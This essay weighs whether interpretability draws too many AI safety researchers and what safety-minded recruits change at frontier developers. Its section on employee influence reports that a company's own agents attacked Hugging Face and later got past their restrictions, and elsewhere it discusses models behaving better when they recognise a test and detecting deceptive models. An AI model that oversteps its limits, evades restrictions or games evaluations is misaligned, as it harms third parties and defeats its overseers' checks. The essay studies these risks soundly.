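Some alumni have founded their own organisations, so the route doesn't lead only to large companies. Former fellows co-founded Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex, and researchers from the latter two now mentor interpretability fellows at MATS. According to MATS, a fellow from summer 2024 co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. The interpretability start-up Goodfire also supplies mentors. Fellows who want to stay in the subject without joining a frontier developer have more choice than Nanda's short list from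 2024 suggests, although most of these employers are small.

Nanda's former fellows are the best-documented group from interpretability. By August 2025, two of the 50 people he had mentored were leading research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and seven (14 percent) were doing interpretability research at frontier developers. That share does not suggest that most interpretability students end up at frontier developers, but it would leave out any former fellow who had joined one of those companies to train its models.

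## Whether interpretability takes too many of the field's researchers

Interpretability has too many researchers if moving one of them to another area of AI safety would reduce risk more than leaving them where they are. The size of the field isn't enough to determine this, because a large field can still need more people, just as a hospital with many more nurses than surgeons can still be short of nurses.

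Some invented numbers show what else matters. Suppose 120 people work on interpretability and 12 on AI control. Suppose too that the first researchers in an area take the most useful projects, so that each doubling of staff reduces risk by the same amount. One more researcher then reduces risk roughly in proportion to:

a ÷ n

Here n is the number of people already in the area and a is the value of doubling that number. Interpretability has ten times as many people as control, so if a doubling is worth the same in both areas, the next researcher does ten times as much good in control. If doubling interpretability is worth ten times as much as doubling control, the next researcher does equal good in either. If it is worth more than that, the next researcher does more good in interpretability.

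Researchers may also be less effective after they switch areas. If doubling interpretability is worth four times as much as doubling control, one more researcher is worth 2.5 times as much in control (1/12) as in interpretability (4/120). Moving an interpretability researcher to control helps only if they would be more than 40 percent as effective there as an ordinary control researcher. Nanda expects he would be much less effective in another area, so he might do more good by staying. Newcomers have no expertise to leave behind, so interpretability could have too many beginners without having too many senior researchers.

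Most of the dispute is about the size of a, which nobody has measured for any area of AI safety, and even n is uncertain.

### How many people work on interpretability

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, lists organisations that do technical AI safety research. McAleese assigned each organisation to one category and estimated its staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). In his first version, the ten organisations in the interpretability category had 122 of the 645 FTEs, or 19 percent.

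Anthropic accounted for 40 of the 122. McAleese put all of Anthropic's listed researchers under interpretability, although the company also works on control, oversight and model welfare. If Anthropic were put in any other category, interpretability's share would fall to 13 percent.

The total leaves out the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, because McAleese put Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs in a miscellaneous category and OpenAI's 15 under "LLM safety". This omission partly offsets the overcount at Anthropic. Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 members in mid-2024 and wanted at least seven more, so 25 of the 40 might work on the subject. Eight people wrote the research programme that Google DeepMind's team published in 2025. With 25 people at Anthropic and eight at Google DeepMind, the total is 115, or 18 percent, very close to the original figure.

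The first version also listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. After a commenter noticed, McAleese replaced the two entries with a single entry of 30 and corrected the total to 629, which hardly changes interpretability's share.

Missing people are a bigger problem. McAleese worked from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and called his final figures intuitive guesses. He listed the Center for Human-Compatible AI with 10 FTEs, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. Another commenter noticed that McAleese had raised his estimates for earlier years since his 2022 count, and calculated that the new total could be too low by 50 to 100 percent if that pattern continued. Many of the missing people may be academics who don't describe their work as AI safety. Some of them study interpretability, so including them could move interpretability's share in either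 direction.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a project of Arb Research, estimates staffing by research topic instead of by employer. It estimates that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents work on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Its estimates are 30 to 60 for tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples and 10 to 30 for comparing models before and after further training.

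Adding up these ranges would count some people several times. Nanda appears under at least five interpretability topics, and the entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability list exactly the same people. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in most of the topics.

The review also estimates that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, training a model on judgements of its output to improve its behaviour. Most large developers have teams that do this before releasing a model. Much of the work probably makes models both safer and more useful to customers, so it is hard to say whether it belongs in a count of safety researchers. If McAleese had included 500 such people, interpretability's share would have been 11 percent.

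Interpretability's share is larger when measured by papers. A 2026 project used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model labelled 2,328 as AI safety papers. It labelled 657 of those as interpretability, more than any other topic, compared with nine as control and five as model organisms. These counts exaggerate the difference in effort, because safety researchers publish much of their work as blog posts and reports, and newer topics have had less time to reach conferences.

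| Count | Interpretability | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, first version | 122 FTEs | 645 FTEs | 19% |
| First version, with Anthropic in another category | 82 FTEs | 645 FTEs | 13% |
| McAleese, corrected version | 122 FTEs | 629 FTEs | 19% |
| Corrected version, plus 500 people on iterative alignment | 122 FTEs | 1,129 FTEs | 11% |
| Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 657 papers | 2,328 papers | 28% |

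*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 history based on public records, reports that the number of preprints on mechanistic interpretability and related methods grew about 19-fold between 2020 and 2025, but its dataset contains only about $1 million in grants for the subject. That is far less than the field costs. If Anthropic paid each of the 17 people on its interpretability team in early 2024 the lowest salary it was advertising for interpretability scientists, their pay alone would come to almost $4.8 million a year.

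The gap suggests that companies and universities pay for most interpretability research, which limits how much anyone else can change the amount being done. A donor can fund other subjects, and MATS reduced interpretability's share of its places, but neither can reassign Anthropic's staff.

### Segerie's case against interpretability

Segerie argued that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability, citing its popularity at hackathons and training programmes. Since nobody knew which research would work, he wanted people to spread out across more research areas. He also worried about applicants who tried hard to get into the most competitive MATS streams, failed and lost motivation. He was less confident that interpretability had too many senior researchers.

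Crowding is a problem only if people could do more good elsewhere, and he spent most of his 2023 critique arguing that they could. He claimed that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it.

Segerie's main example was catching a deceptive model. One proposal, enumerative safety, is to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. Segerie thought this could not work, because a feature isn't dangerous in itself. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might only show that the model can recognise a gun. The abilities that worried him, such as hacking, depend on many ordinary parts working together, such as knowledge of the date or of what a user needs. Removing those parts would make the model less useful.

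Segerie also thought interpretability mostly explained discoveries already made by other means. For example, researchers tested models during training and noticed that the models suddenly became good at copying repeated text. They then looked inside the models and found that induction heads appeared at the same time. If Google DeepMind announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, Segerie expected that it would have relied heavily on ordinary prompting to do so.

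The explanations were incomplete. Researchers at Redwood Research tested an account of induction heads in a model with only two layers, and after four rounds of refinement it explained only 86 percent of the behaviour on their measure. A commenter on the critique described a harsher test, in which researchers replace part of a model with their explanation of it and see how well the model still predicts text. The altered model usually did worse than a much smaller model, even though researchers had chosen the parts that were easiest to explain.

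Segerie preferred monitoring what models write. He expected the first AI systems able to cause a catastrophe would have to plan in written steps, which people or other models could read. Researchers could study how to keep those steps in understandable English, and governments could require it.

Segerie had quoted Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, on how hard it would be to detect deception with interpretability. Hubinger replied that the other methods were even harder. A model doesn't have to write down its deception in readable form. Hubinger also thought that good safety evaluations would probably need interpretability, and that governments might come to rely on such evaluations.

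The shutdown case supports Segerie's argument, because Nanda's team solved it without looking inside the model. But that model wasn't deceptive, so the case is weak evidence against Hubinger's objection, which is about deceptive models.

Segerie has since written that some of his claims are now incorrect. He became more optimistic about what interpretability could achieve, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and related ways of finding and changing concepts inside a model. He still stood by his view of the field's priorities.

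The methods that changed his mind have a mixed record. The *Shallow review* lists 44 papers and posts on sparse coding from the year it covers, along with several critiques. According to one critique, sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. According to another, they can produce interpretations even of an untrained network, which has learned nothing to interpret. Researchers therefore need to check the results carefully before using these methods to find out what a model is hiding.

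Some of Segerie's proposed alternatives have also become less neglected. He thought AI governance was short of people compared with technical alignment research. In 2025 McAleese counted about 500 FTEs in governance, policy, advocacy and other non-technical safety work, compared with 604 at active technical organisations. The non-technical figure includes people who work on AI ethics in general, so it overstates how many work on catastrophic risk. Even so, advice from 2023 about which areas need people may no longer apply.

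### Research without a plan for using it

The AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with Segerie's way of judging research. He wrote that big breakthroughs make possible things that were very hard to imagine beforehand. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo considered interpretability the best bet for a more principled understanding of deep learning and thought this was enough to recommend it.

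He also criticised alignment researchers for their habit of working backwards from the outcome they want. He thought they should spend more time looking for research that gives useful feedback now, and that most machine-learning researchers make the opposite mistake.

Segerie objected that this argument could justify almost any research. He still wanted to compare the benefits and harms of each area.

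That is a fair objection to the examples. Electricity and astronomy turned out to be useful, but the comparison leaves out basic research that led nowhere. Ngo's case therefore depends on his second claim, that interpretability is an especially good way to understand neural networks.

Another commenter disputed that claim and suggested studying the mathematics of training directly. One such theory, the neural tangent kernel, gives a simplified description of what networks learn. If it explained 80 percent of a model's behaviour, the commenter wrote, interpretability could help explain the other 20 percent. Without a theory, researchers wouldn't know which of their findings were surprising.

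Ngo agreed that such theories were worth thinking about but doubted that they could explain how networks relate to the real world. He thought interpretability had already produced general findings, such as induction heads and superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. Another researcher added that a good theory should predict results like the representation of the board inside the Othello network, and that most current theories don't.

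Ngo and Segerie disagreed less about staffing than their argument suggests. Ngo accepted that, based on Segerie's figures, junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. Advising the next beginner to work on something else is compatible with thinking the field is extremely valuable.

They disagreed more about the remedy. Ngo thought people chose interpretability mainly because they saw nothing else as promising, and that the best way to change this was to explain clearly why other areas were worth working on. Segerie had listed many alternatives but admitted that he hadn't made a full case for governance, and a student who read only his critique would learn much more about interpretability's problems than about the alternatives.

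### Visible progress and hard problems

Critics also say that people choose interpretability because progress there is easy to see, like someone who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. A commenter on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* thought this had caused a dramatic misallocation of researchers. Interpretability is easy to defend because it lets people show that they have done real work, and because better tools would help a little in many possible futures. The commenter complained that too few people were working on a complete plan for aligning advanced AI. Existing plans often assume excellent interpretability tools and leave other difficulties unsolved.

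One reply is that a neglected problem can't use more people if nobody knows how to start. Few researchers work on such a problem, so n is small, but a may be small too. Ten talented beginners might spend a year on it and produce nothing that others could build on.

This works as a defence against critics who want more people on conceptual problems, such as how to oversee an AI much smarter than its overseers. It works less well against those who want more people in areas that already have plenty of manageable experiments. McAleese lists 100 FTEs at three organisations that mainly run evaluations, so other empirical areas can also employ many people.

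Defenders also point out that skills learned in interpretability transfer to areas such as control. Time spent on interpretability may therefore be useful training even if the research isn't useful. An ARENA organiser replied to Segerie that students on the programme became more positive about technical safety research in general, while some became more positive about interpretability and others less.

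But if skills transfer easily, it is also easy to move people to other areas, which weakens the reason for leaving them in a crowded field. Like Segerie's honeypot plan, the argument works only if enough beginners later leave interpretability, and nobody has counted how many do.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Segerie was particularly critical of the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and asked for a written plan of what they expected to achieve. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that colleagues had quite different views, and described the work as a bet on new tools that could make other alignment methods possible.

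About two years later, the Google DeepMind team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes a year-long shift from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well. Wiblin had already reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious form of interpretability "probably dead".

Under the new approach, researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable problem that stands in for the one they care about. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or adding a vector to its activations, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail. Google DeepMind still allows curiosity-driven research, but recommends limiting the time spent on it and then using a proxy task to check whether the findings are useful.

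In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness as an example. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which makes the test less informative. Researchers can look for the pattern of activity that goes with this awareness, suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. For this problem, adding or subtracting a simple vector worked better than more complex methods.

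The shift makes it harder to tell whether interpretability has too many people. Google DeepMind says its programme includes much work that isn't mechanistic interpretability. A team member who spends a month reading models' written reasoning is doing what Segerie recommended, but would still appear as an interpretability researcher in most counts. The field can therefore correct some of its overinvestment without any change in the number of people counted as interpretability researchers.

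Google DeepMind also calls on more researchers in companies and universities to take a pragmatic approach. The *Shallow review* already gives pragmatic interpretability its own entry, with 30 to 60 FTEs, although some of these people are also counted in other entries.

Critics have attacked the programme from two sides. On one side, a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued, like Ngo, that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have said how their theories would change the world, least of all before developing them. A team that stops following its curiosity when a proxy task shows no benefit might abandon this kind of work.

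Another critic argued in 2026 that the programme's researchers take on the extra work of looking inside a model, but then have to compete with people who only improve its behaviour and don't care how. The critic said that projects survive if they improve the chosen measurement, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works, and wanted researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving results.

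The critic's example was a method in which one language model describes another's activations in plain words. Its developers acknowledge that the description may include things that aren't in the activations. The method also doesn't show which part of the activations produced which part of the description. A safety team might read that a model suspected it was being tested when the describing model had only guessed this from context.

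This is a serious weakness in that method, but it doesn't show that pragmatic research in general must fail. A good proxy task could expose the problem. For instance, researchers could plant a known secret in a model and check how often the description matches it. The critic's argument about incentives is stronger, since a higher score is easier to report than a better understanding.

If simple prompting usually works best, a team gains less from employing interpretability specialists. Google DeepMind answers that researchers should choose problems that suit their strengths. For a student who hasn't yet developed particular strengths, the programme is a reason to learn several methods.

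### What experts would prioritise

A survey of experts could help settle where the next researcher should go. In *Expert Survey*, 53 experts from universities, companies and civil society rated 105 areas of AI safety and security research from one to five on importance and on how much progress $10 million could produce. The second rating is useful because it estimates what additional money would achieve, not the value of everything the field has done so far.

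The areas that experts rated most promising included tests for particular dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and deception. They also included work on overseeing AI agents and on understanding how new abilities emerge as models grow. Interpretability isn't among the examples in the summary of the results, but the summary lists only some of the highest-rated areas. Research on how abilities emerge may also use interpretability, and such research is close to the basic understanding that Ngo wanted.

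The researchers encouraged people to rate only areas they knew well. This should make each rating better informed, but it makes areas harder to compare. People who know an area well have often chosen to work in it, so its rating may partly reflect their enthusiasm. Individual areas also have few ratings, an average of about ten if each expert rated 20 areas.

Money and people also aren't interchangeable. An area might make good use of $10 million for computing power but have little use for ten more beginners. A better survey for this purpose would ask experts, for each pair of areas, where they would send a particular kind of researcher, such as a new graduate or an experienced engineer. It would separately report the answers of people who work in neither area.

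### If AI systems do more of the research

All these comparisons rest on the assumption that people will keep doing most of the work. Olah has suggested that existing approaches may not be enough and that researchers may have to use AI to automate interpretability. AI systems are likely to be most useful where they can run many experiments and check the results quickly, and the chance to work this way is much of what attracts beginners to interpretability.

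In that case, another researcher who can run standard experiments would add less, as if the field already had many more staff. But someone still has to decide whether an explanation is right, which took three papers for group composition. If AI systems produce plausible explanations faster than people can check them, researchers who can spot the bad ones may become more valuable.

Segerie warned that automatically turning a large model into readable code would make the model easier to inspect, but also much easier to improve. He thought this could allow AI systems to start improving themselves, especially if people relied on an automated process to write the code.

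AI systems can also write evaluations and test safeguards, so automation could change other areas just as much. It reduces the need for people in interpretability relative to those areas only if it advances faster in interpretability. A beginner who needs two years of training can't know which experiments will still need a person by the end, which is a reason to practise checking results as well as producing them.

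## What safety-minded recruits change inside a frontier developer

An interpretability researcher who leaves a non-profit for Anthropic may go on studying the same questions with the same tools. Her move gives the company a skilled employee but doesn't enlarge the field. Whether it reduces risk depends on what she would have done otherwise, how long she keeps doing safety work, and whether people like her change how the company behaves.

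### Counting safety staff

Suppose frontier developers hire N people for safety jobs. A share r of them would otherwise have done safety work elsewhere, and a share p later move to capabilities work. The developers keep N(1 − p) of them in safety, while other employers miss out on Nr, so the total number of safety staff changes by:

N(1 − p) − Nr = N(1 − r − p)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers hire 100 people and 15 of them move to capabilities work, so p is 0.15. If 60 of the 100 would otherwise have done safety work elsewhere, the number of people doing safety work rises by 25. If 85 would have, the number stays the same, and if 95 would have, it falls by ten.

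Nobody knows what share of interpretability recruits end up doing work other than safety, or what share would have done safety work anyway. The MATS alumni surveys suggest that the first share is about 4 percent, though more than half of the alumni didn't reply. If it were that low, hiring by companies would increase the number of safety staff unless the second share were above 96 percent. Critics of this recruiting route therefore need to show either that the first share is much higher or that the hiring does harm that this count leaves out.

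The count leaves out a lot because it treats all researchers as equally useful wherever they work. If access to a company's models made researchers there 1.5 times as productive, the case with no net change would become a gain worth about 42 researchers. That gain could disappear if companies mainly hired the best people from small non-profits.

Accounting for replacement hires can also turn the gain into a loss. Suppose the company would otherwise have filled all 100 jobs with ordinary engineers from outside AI safety, half of whom would later have moved to capabilities work. Without the safety-minded recruits, there would be 50 safety staff at the company and 60 elsewhere, or 110 in total. With them, there are 85, which is 25 fewer. The simple count, which ignores replacements, gives a gain of 25.

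This matters less if the company couldn't have filled the jobs, and Kidd's account of hiring managers struggling to find good enough people suggests that some would have stayed empty. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours is also sceptical of replaceability arguments. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024), it notes that someone who gets an offer will probably do the job better than the next candidate. It makes this point about harmful jobs, where better work means more harm, but the point applies equally to useful ones.

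### The case for joining

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, weighed most of the arguments in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's "constitution", which sets out how the company wants the model to behave. Most of his reasons and doubts would also apply to an interpretability recruit, although that wasn't his role.

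Carlsmith puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He writes that in a wiser world nobody would allow Anthropic or its competitors to try. He took the job at Anthropic because he thinks frontier developers can do some useful things better than outsiders can, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. His examples include safety research on the newest models, demonstrations of frightening behaviour, and support for good regulation.

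Carlsmith thinks it can be right to work for a company that does more harm than good. As a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. But one person's work can push in a different direction from the rest. Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic, have jobs that seem right to him, though he acknowledges relying on intuition here.

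Carlsmith's move to Anthropic did not increase the number of people working on AI safety, because he was already one of them. It could help only if he does better work there or influences the company. He expects to do better work because he thinks his background suits work on the constitution particularly well, but he chose not to explain what else he might have done. One reader thought his essay read like a full case for not working at Anthropic and wanted him to campaign for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith disagreed about how strong the objections were.

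80,000 Hours gives similar advice but distinguishes more sharply between jobs. It lists interpretability among the safety jobs that can be worth taking even at a company that makes things more dangerous overall. It says the great majority of other jobs at frontier developers, including sales and communications, probably speed up progress towards very powerful AI, and it recommends avoiding them unless the applicant feels "awesome" about the company's leadership as a force for good. Its overall verdict is "it's complicated". When 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) announced the update, they said that events since the first version had made them more concerned.

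Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours are not entirely independent sources. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is 80,000 Hours' largest funder, and one of the funder's co-founders is married to Anthropic's president. 80,000 Hours discloses the connection, and both it and Carlsmith are somewhat critical of the company.

Access is the most concrete benefit for interpretability researchers. Anthropic says it uses its team's methods in safety audits of its most advanced models. The research on evaluation awareness that Nanda praised shows that auditors can check whether a model still behaves well when it no longer recognises a test.

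An outsider can't audit an unreleased commercial model unless the company grants access. But most interpretability research isn't an audit, and as Kidd points out, excellent papers have come from work on open models. A researcher who wants to understand how networks represent facts gains much less from joining a developer than one who wants to find out whether the next Claude is safe to release.

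Some people in AI safety think the priority should be to slow or stop frontier development, which Carlsmith calls "capability restraint". Working at a company that would have to slow down seems to conflict with that goal. Carlsmith replies that a pause would mostly provide time for safety research, which somebody still has to do. He adds that companies can help bring restraint about, for example by publishing credible evidence that their own models are dangerous.

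### Legitimacy and speed

Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, opened an office in Berkeley in 2021 for people working on existential risk and related causes. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* explains that it closed the office about a year and a half later, partly because of Anthropic. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes Habryka's worry that Anthropic planned to do a lot of capabilities research so that it would have "a seat at the table when AI gets really dangerous", and then to be more careful than everyone else.

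Under the plan, Anthropic must stay close to the frontier or lose the seat. Every strong recruit helps it stay there to some extent, even one who never trains a commercial model, because safety research also makes the company look trustworthy. Another critic worried that developers would use such research to avoid stricter rules and to attract more idealistic engineers. Burbano's experiments make the recruiting effect plausible. An interpretability paper might bring in an engineer who then spends years making models more capable, and the staffing model would not account for that work at all.

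Carlsmith took this problem seriously enough to write several thousand words about how far he endorses Anthropic. Most recruits don't write anything like that, and readers can't tell from a list of employees which of them have doubts.

Another critic of his reasoning tried to quantify the harm of speeding up AI developers. Suppose the developers have a 20 percent chance of working out how to align superintelligence, while non-profits would have an 80 percent chance if they had enough time. A recruit might raise the developers' chance by 0.01 percent of its value, from 20 to 20.002 percent. If the recruit also speeds up the company, and the lost time cuts the non-profits' chance by 0.0025 percent of its value, from 80 to 79.998 percent, the harm cancels the benefit.

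The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on giving the non-profits an 80 percent chance of success. They would need enough time to finish, and one person's refusal to join Anthropic doesn't give them that time while several other companies are racing. If their realistic chance were 10 percent, the same proportional loss would be only an eighth of what the recruit gains. The critic's argument is strongest for people who believe a long pause is achievable.

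### How commercial priorities reach safety teams

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay against joining frontier developers, discusses recruits who plan to do safety research and refuse capabilities work. It calls such plans noble but says the recruits badly misread the companies' priorities and incentives.

Pressure on safety-minded recruits may begin before they start work. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting, during the application process, that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for other roles, though it gives no numbers and doesn't name the companies. It advises employees to watch for changes to their role that would keep it from having the effect they wanted.

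Leo Gao, who researches interpretability at OpenAI, wrote in an online discussion that the company explicitly encourages safety work that also improves capabilities. He said his colleagues see the overlap as an advantage and are generally confused when he says that safety work should ideally not advance capabilities. He also said the company values getting things into products much more than writing papers.

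Gao said he had never met resistance when he published research that drew attention to existential risk. He thought the larger problem was that people had little incentive to do such research. Another participant, who had worked at OpenAI, said they had met resistance on several projects. Gao then acknowledged that he had probably been lucky and was unusually willing to ignore incentives.

Gao's remarks carry some weight because he criticised his employer under his own name while still working there, but they are one person's view of one company. In another discussion, a critic claimed that safety teams at most developers exist mainly to reassure the public and make models more obedient. An interpretability researcher replied that this seemed "very false" at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and fairly false at OpenAI. The researcher thought it depended on how good a team was at finding useful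 work that the rest of the company wouldn't resist. For example, a developer has an obvious commercial reason to stop its models from helping with bioterrorism.

The critic then cited Gao's remarks about OpenAI and conceded that Google DeepMind and Anthropic might be somewhat better, but still thought the companies were using their excellent teams for the wrong purpose. Neither side offered much evidence. Google DeepMind insists on recruits who worry about existential risk, which fits the more favourable view, but a team can hire committed people and still steer them towards whatever helps the product.

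Another commenter, drawing partly on personal experience, guessed that less than half of the safety staff focused on existential risk at AI companies were funded directly because their work was commercially useful. The commenter thought a decent number of these staff ended up following commercial incentives anyway. Some did so knowingly, because they believed useful work would get more support or that their employer's success was good for the world, while others came to overestimate how much a project reduced severe risks.

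This kind of drift doesn't affect p, because someone who joined to detect deception and now helps a chatbot follow instructions may keep the same manager and job title. If 85 of 100 recruits stay in safety but 30 of them do work the company would have done anyway for commercial reasons, only 55 are reducing severe risks. With an r of 0.60, the gain of 25 becomes a loss of five. These numbers are also invented, but they show why records of transfers between teams could miss much of what critics fear.

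### Shares, colleagues and freedom to speak

High pay can make a job hard to leave, and companies often structure pay to reward people who stay for the first few years. 80,000 Hours reports that some employees stay longer than they think they should. It advises recruits to keep savings, friends and sources of information outside the company, and to avoid talking only to people who depend on the company's success.

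Owning shares creates a more specific conflict of interest. Suppose an employee owns $2 million in company shares and finds a problem that could delay a model. If the delay would cut the company's value by a tenth, reporting the problem could cost her $200,000. Most employees would presumably still report an obvious danger, but the money is more likely to influence them when the evidence is ambiguous, as interpretability results often are.

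Carlsmith said he would try to stay financially comfortable with leaving Anthropic and with its shares losing value. In a comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader asked why he felt comfortable taking shares at all, since his judgement of Claude might one day suggest that further training was unsafe. The reader considered it a basic precaution not to have a huge sum at stake in that case. Carlsmith had already admitted in the essay that some risk of distorted incentives remained, and that a person with influence over safety decisions can affect the value of their shares much more directly than an outside investor can.

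Colleagues may influence a recruit at least as much as money. 80,000 Hours doubts that someone worried about AI will completely change their mind at a company whose leaders share some of the worry, but it thinks they might gradually take the risks less seriously. They might also learn something that ought to change their mind. Recruits can find it hard to tell which has happened, and Carlsmith didn't want to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' views.

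Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated what he could say in public. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his own work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A well-known writer may get such terms more easily than a new graduate on an interpretability team. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that they had signed. Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements. Carlsmith called this bad and said the company no longer enforced them.

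The agreements make it harder to learn from people's careers. If unhappy former staff couldn't speak, their silence is weak evidence of how many regretted joining.

### Careers that researchers have described

In the clearest example of a transfer between teams, Ameisen describes moving from commercial fine-tuning to safety work in interpretability. If he would otherwise have kept fine-tuning, his move added a safety researcher without taking one from anyone else.

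Gao, who has stayed at OpenAI, said that doing the alignment work he thinks matters in the long run means fewer promotions and less respect from colleagues. He has become somewhat more pragmatic over time, because ignoring incentives is sometimes "just dumb", and he admitted that nobody can avoid caring a little about status and money. He guessed that these disincentives would make OpenAI much less pleasant for most people who tried similar work.

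That suggests p could vary widely between people in the same team. A company might keep its most stubborn researchers in safety for a decade while others gradually move to projects that their colleagues admire. It also makes Gao a poor guide to the average recruit, as he recognised.

Carlsmith, who had just accepted his job, described what would make him leave. If he couldn't write in public as much as he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to go. He thought he would most likely leave for better work elsewhere, rather than over an ethical objection. He also hoped he would admit it if he came to think the move was a mistake. Writing down such conditions before starting lets other people hold him to them, and gives him a record of what he believed before he had new colleagues and shares in the company.

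None of these three people moved from interpretability into capabilities work, the career path critics worry about most. People who make that move have little reason to explain it in public, especially if many of their friends would disapprove. The move may also not feel like a decision, especially to people in something like Anthropic's joint group with the pretraining team, who never have a departure to announce.

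### What employees have managed to change

Employees can force a frontier developer to act. In autumn 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged dishonesty. Employees brought him back by threatening to leave, and most of the board was gone soon afterwards. 80,000 Hours sees the episode as a reason to doubt that OpenAI's leadership or structure would reliably put safety first.

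Safety staff acting by themselves had less success. OpenAI had publicly promised its "superalignment" team 20 percent of the company's computing power, but reportedly didn't provide it. In spring 2024 several senior members of the team resigned and complained of a lack of support. Their resignations may have informed the public, but OpenAI then dissolved the team.

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page that encourages employees of frontier developers to seek career advice, describes some smaller successes. It reports that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's political activities, which led to meaningful clarifications and commitments, but it doesn't specify them. It also mentions people who gained influence after leaving, such as Jade Leung, OpenAI's former governance lead, who became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither example involves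 interpretability.

Anthropic should be a good place to look for the influence of safety-minded recruits, because so many of them work there. Carlsmith accepted that his move there would add to a concentration of talent that already worried him. In 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied further development to safeguards, and 80,000 Hours thinks it encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies. For a while, this was one of the best examples of a safety-minded company changing its industry.

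In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's large safety-minded workforce did not keep the pledge in place. Some of those employees may have supported the change, because if one careful company paused, a less careful one could take the lead. If so, the staff had influence and used it in a way that many outside critics disliked.

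Carlsmith had anticipated this sort of problem three months earlier. He was wary of arguments for joining Anthropic that relied on it doing the right thing at great cost to its business, and he thought revisions to such policies showed the limits of voluntary commitments. 80,000 Hours likewise says the chance to influence a company's decisions should be a bonus, and probably not a big reason to take a job.

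In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, so concern about the speed of development extended well beyond a few dissidents. The signature count doesn't indicate how many signatories worked on interpretability, whether they became concerned before or after joining, or whether any company changed its plans because of them.

OpenAI did pause part of the training of its newest models for two weeks later that summer, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The title suggests that OpenAI was responding to an attack in July by its own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That is a simpler explanation than employee pressure, since it would have been hard to carry on as before. OpenAI paused more training in September, again after its agents had got past their restrictions.

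Employees may still have mattered, because somebody has to notice an incident, investigate it and argue for stopping. But the pauses took place at the company whose safety incentives Gao had criticised, and they followed embarrassing failures. Those failures explain the pauses at least as well as the influence of recruits does. An interpretability team's influence would be clearer if a company delayed a model because of something the team had found inside it, before the model had done any damage.

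### Whether published interpretability has advanced capabilities

A recruit who only does safety work can still speed up AI development if other people use their findings. Segerie thought this had already happened. One of his examples was the "logit lens", which reads a language model's best guess at the next word from a middle layer instead of the last one. If that guess is already right, software can stop there and save the remaining computation. A paper on faster inference used a very similar method but didn't cite the logit lens, so its authors may have had the idea independently.

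The most disputed example is Hyena, an alternative to the transformer. A transformer's attention mechanism compares each word with the words before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Hyena belongs to a family of designs that try to avoid this growth. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* cites it as a case of interpretability helping capabilities, and Segerie similarly believed that work on induction heads had led to better architectures.

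A commenter replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that wouldn't have happened otherwise. They thought a paper introducing a technique is weak evidence that the technique is any good, and suspected that most designs of this kind disappoint. They admitted they hadn't looked closely at Hyena.

The example depends on two disputed claims, that interpretability influenced the design and that the design improved the models that matter. The first is plausible, since Nanda had a similar impression of the S4 paper. Nobody in the discussion showed that the second is true, and outsiders would find it hard to settle because frontier developers have reasons to keep quiet about the architectures they use.

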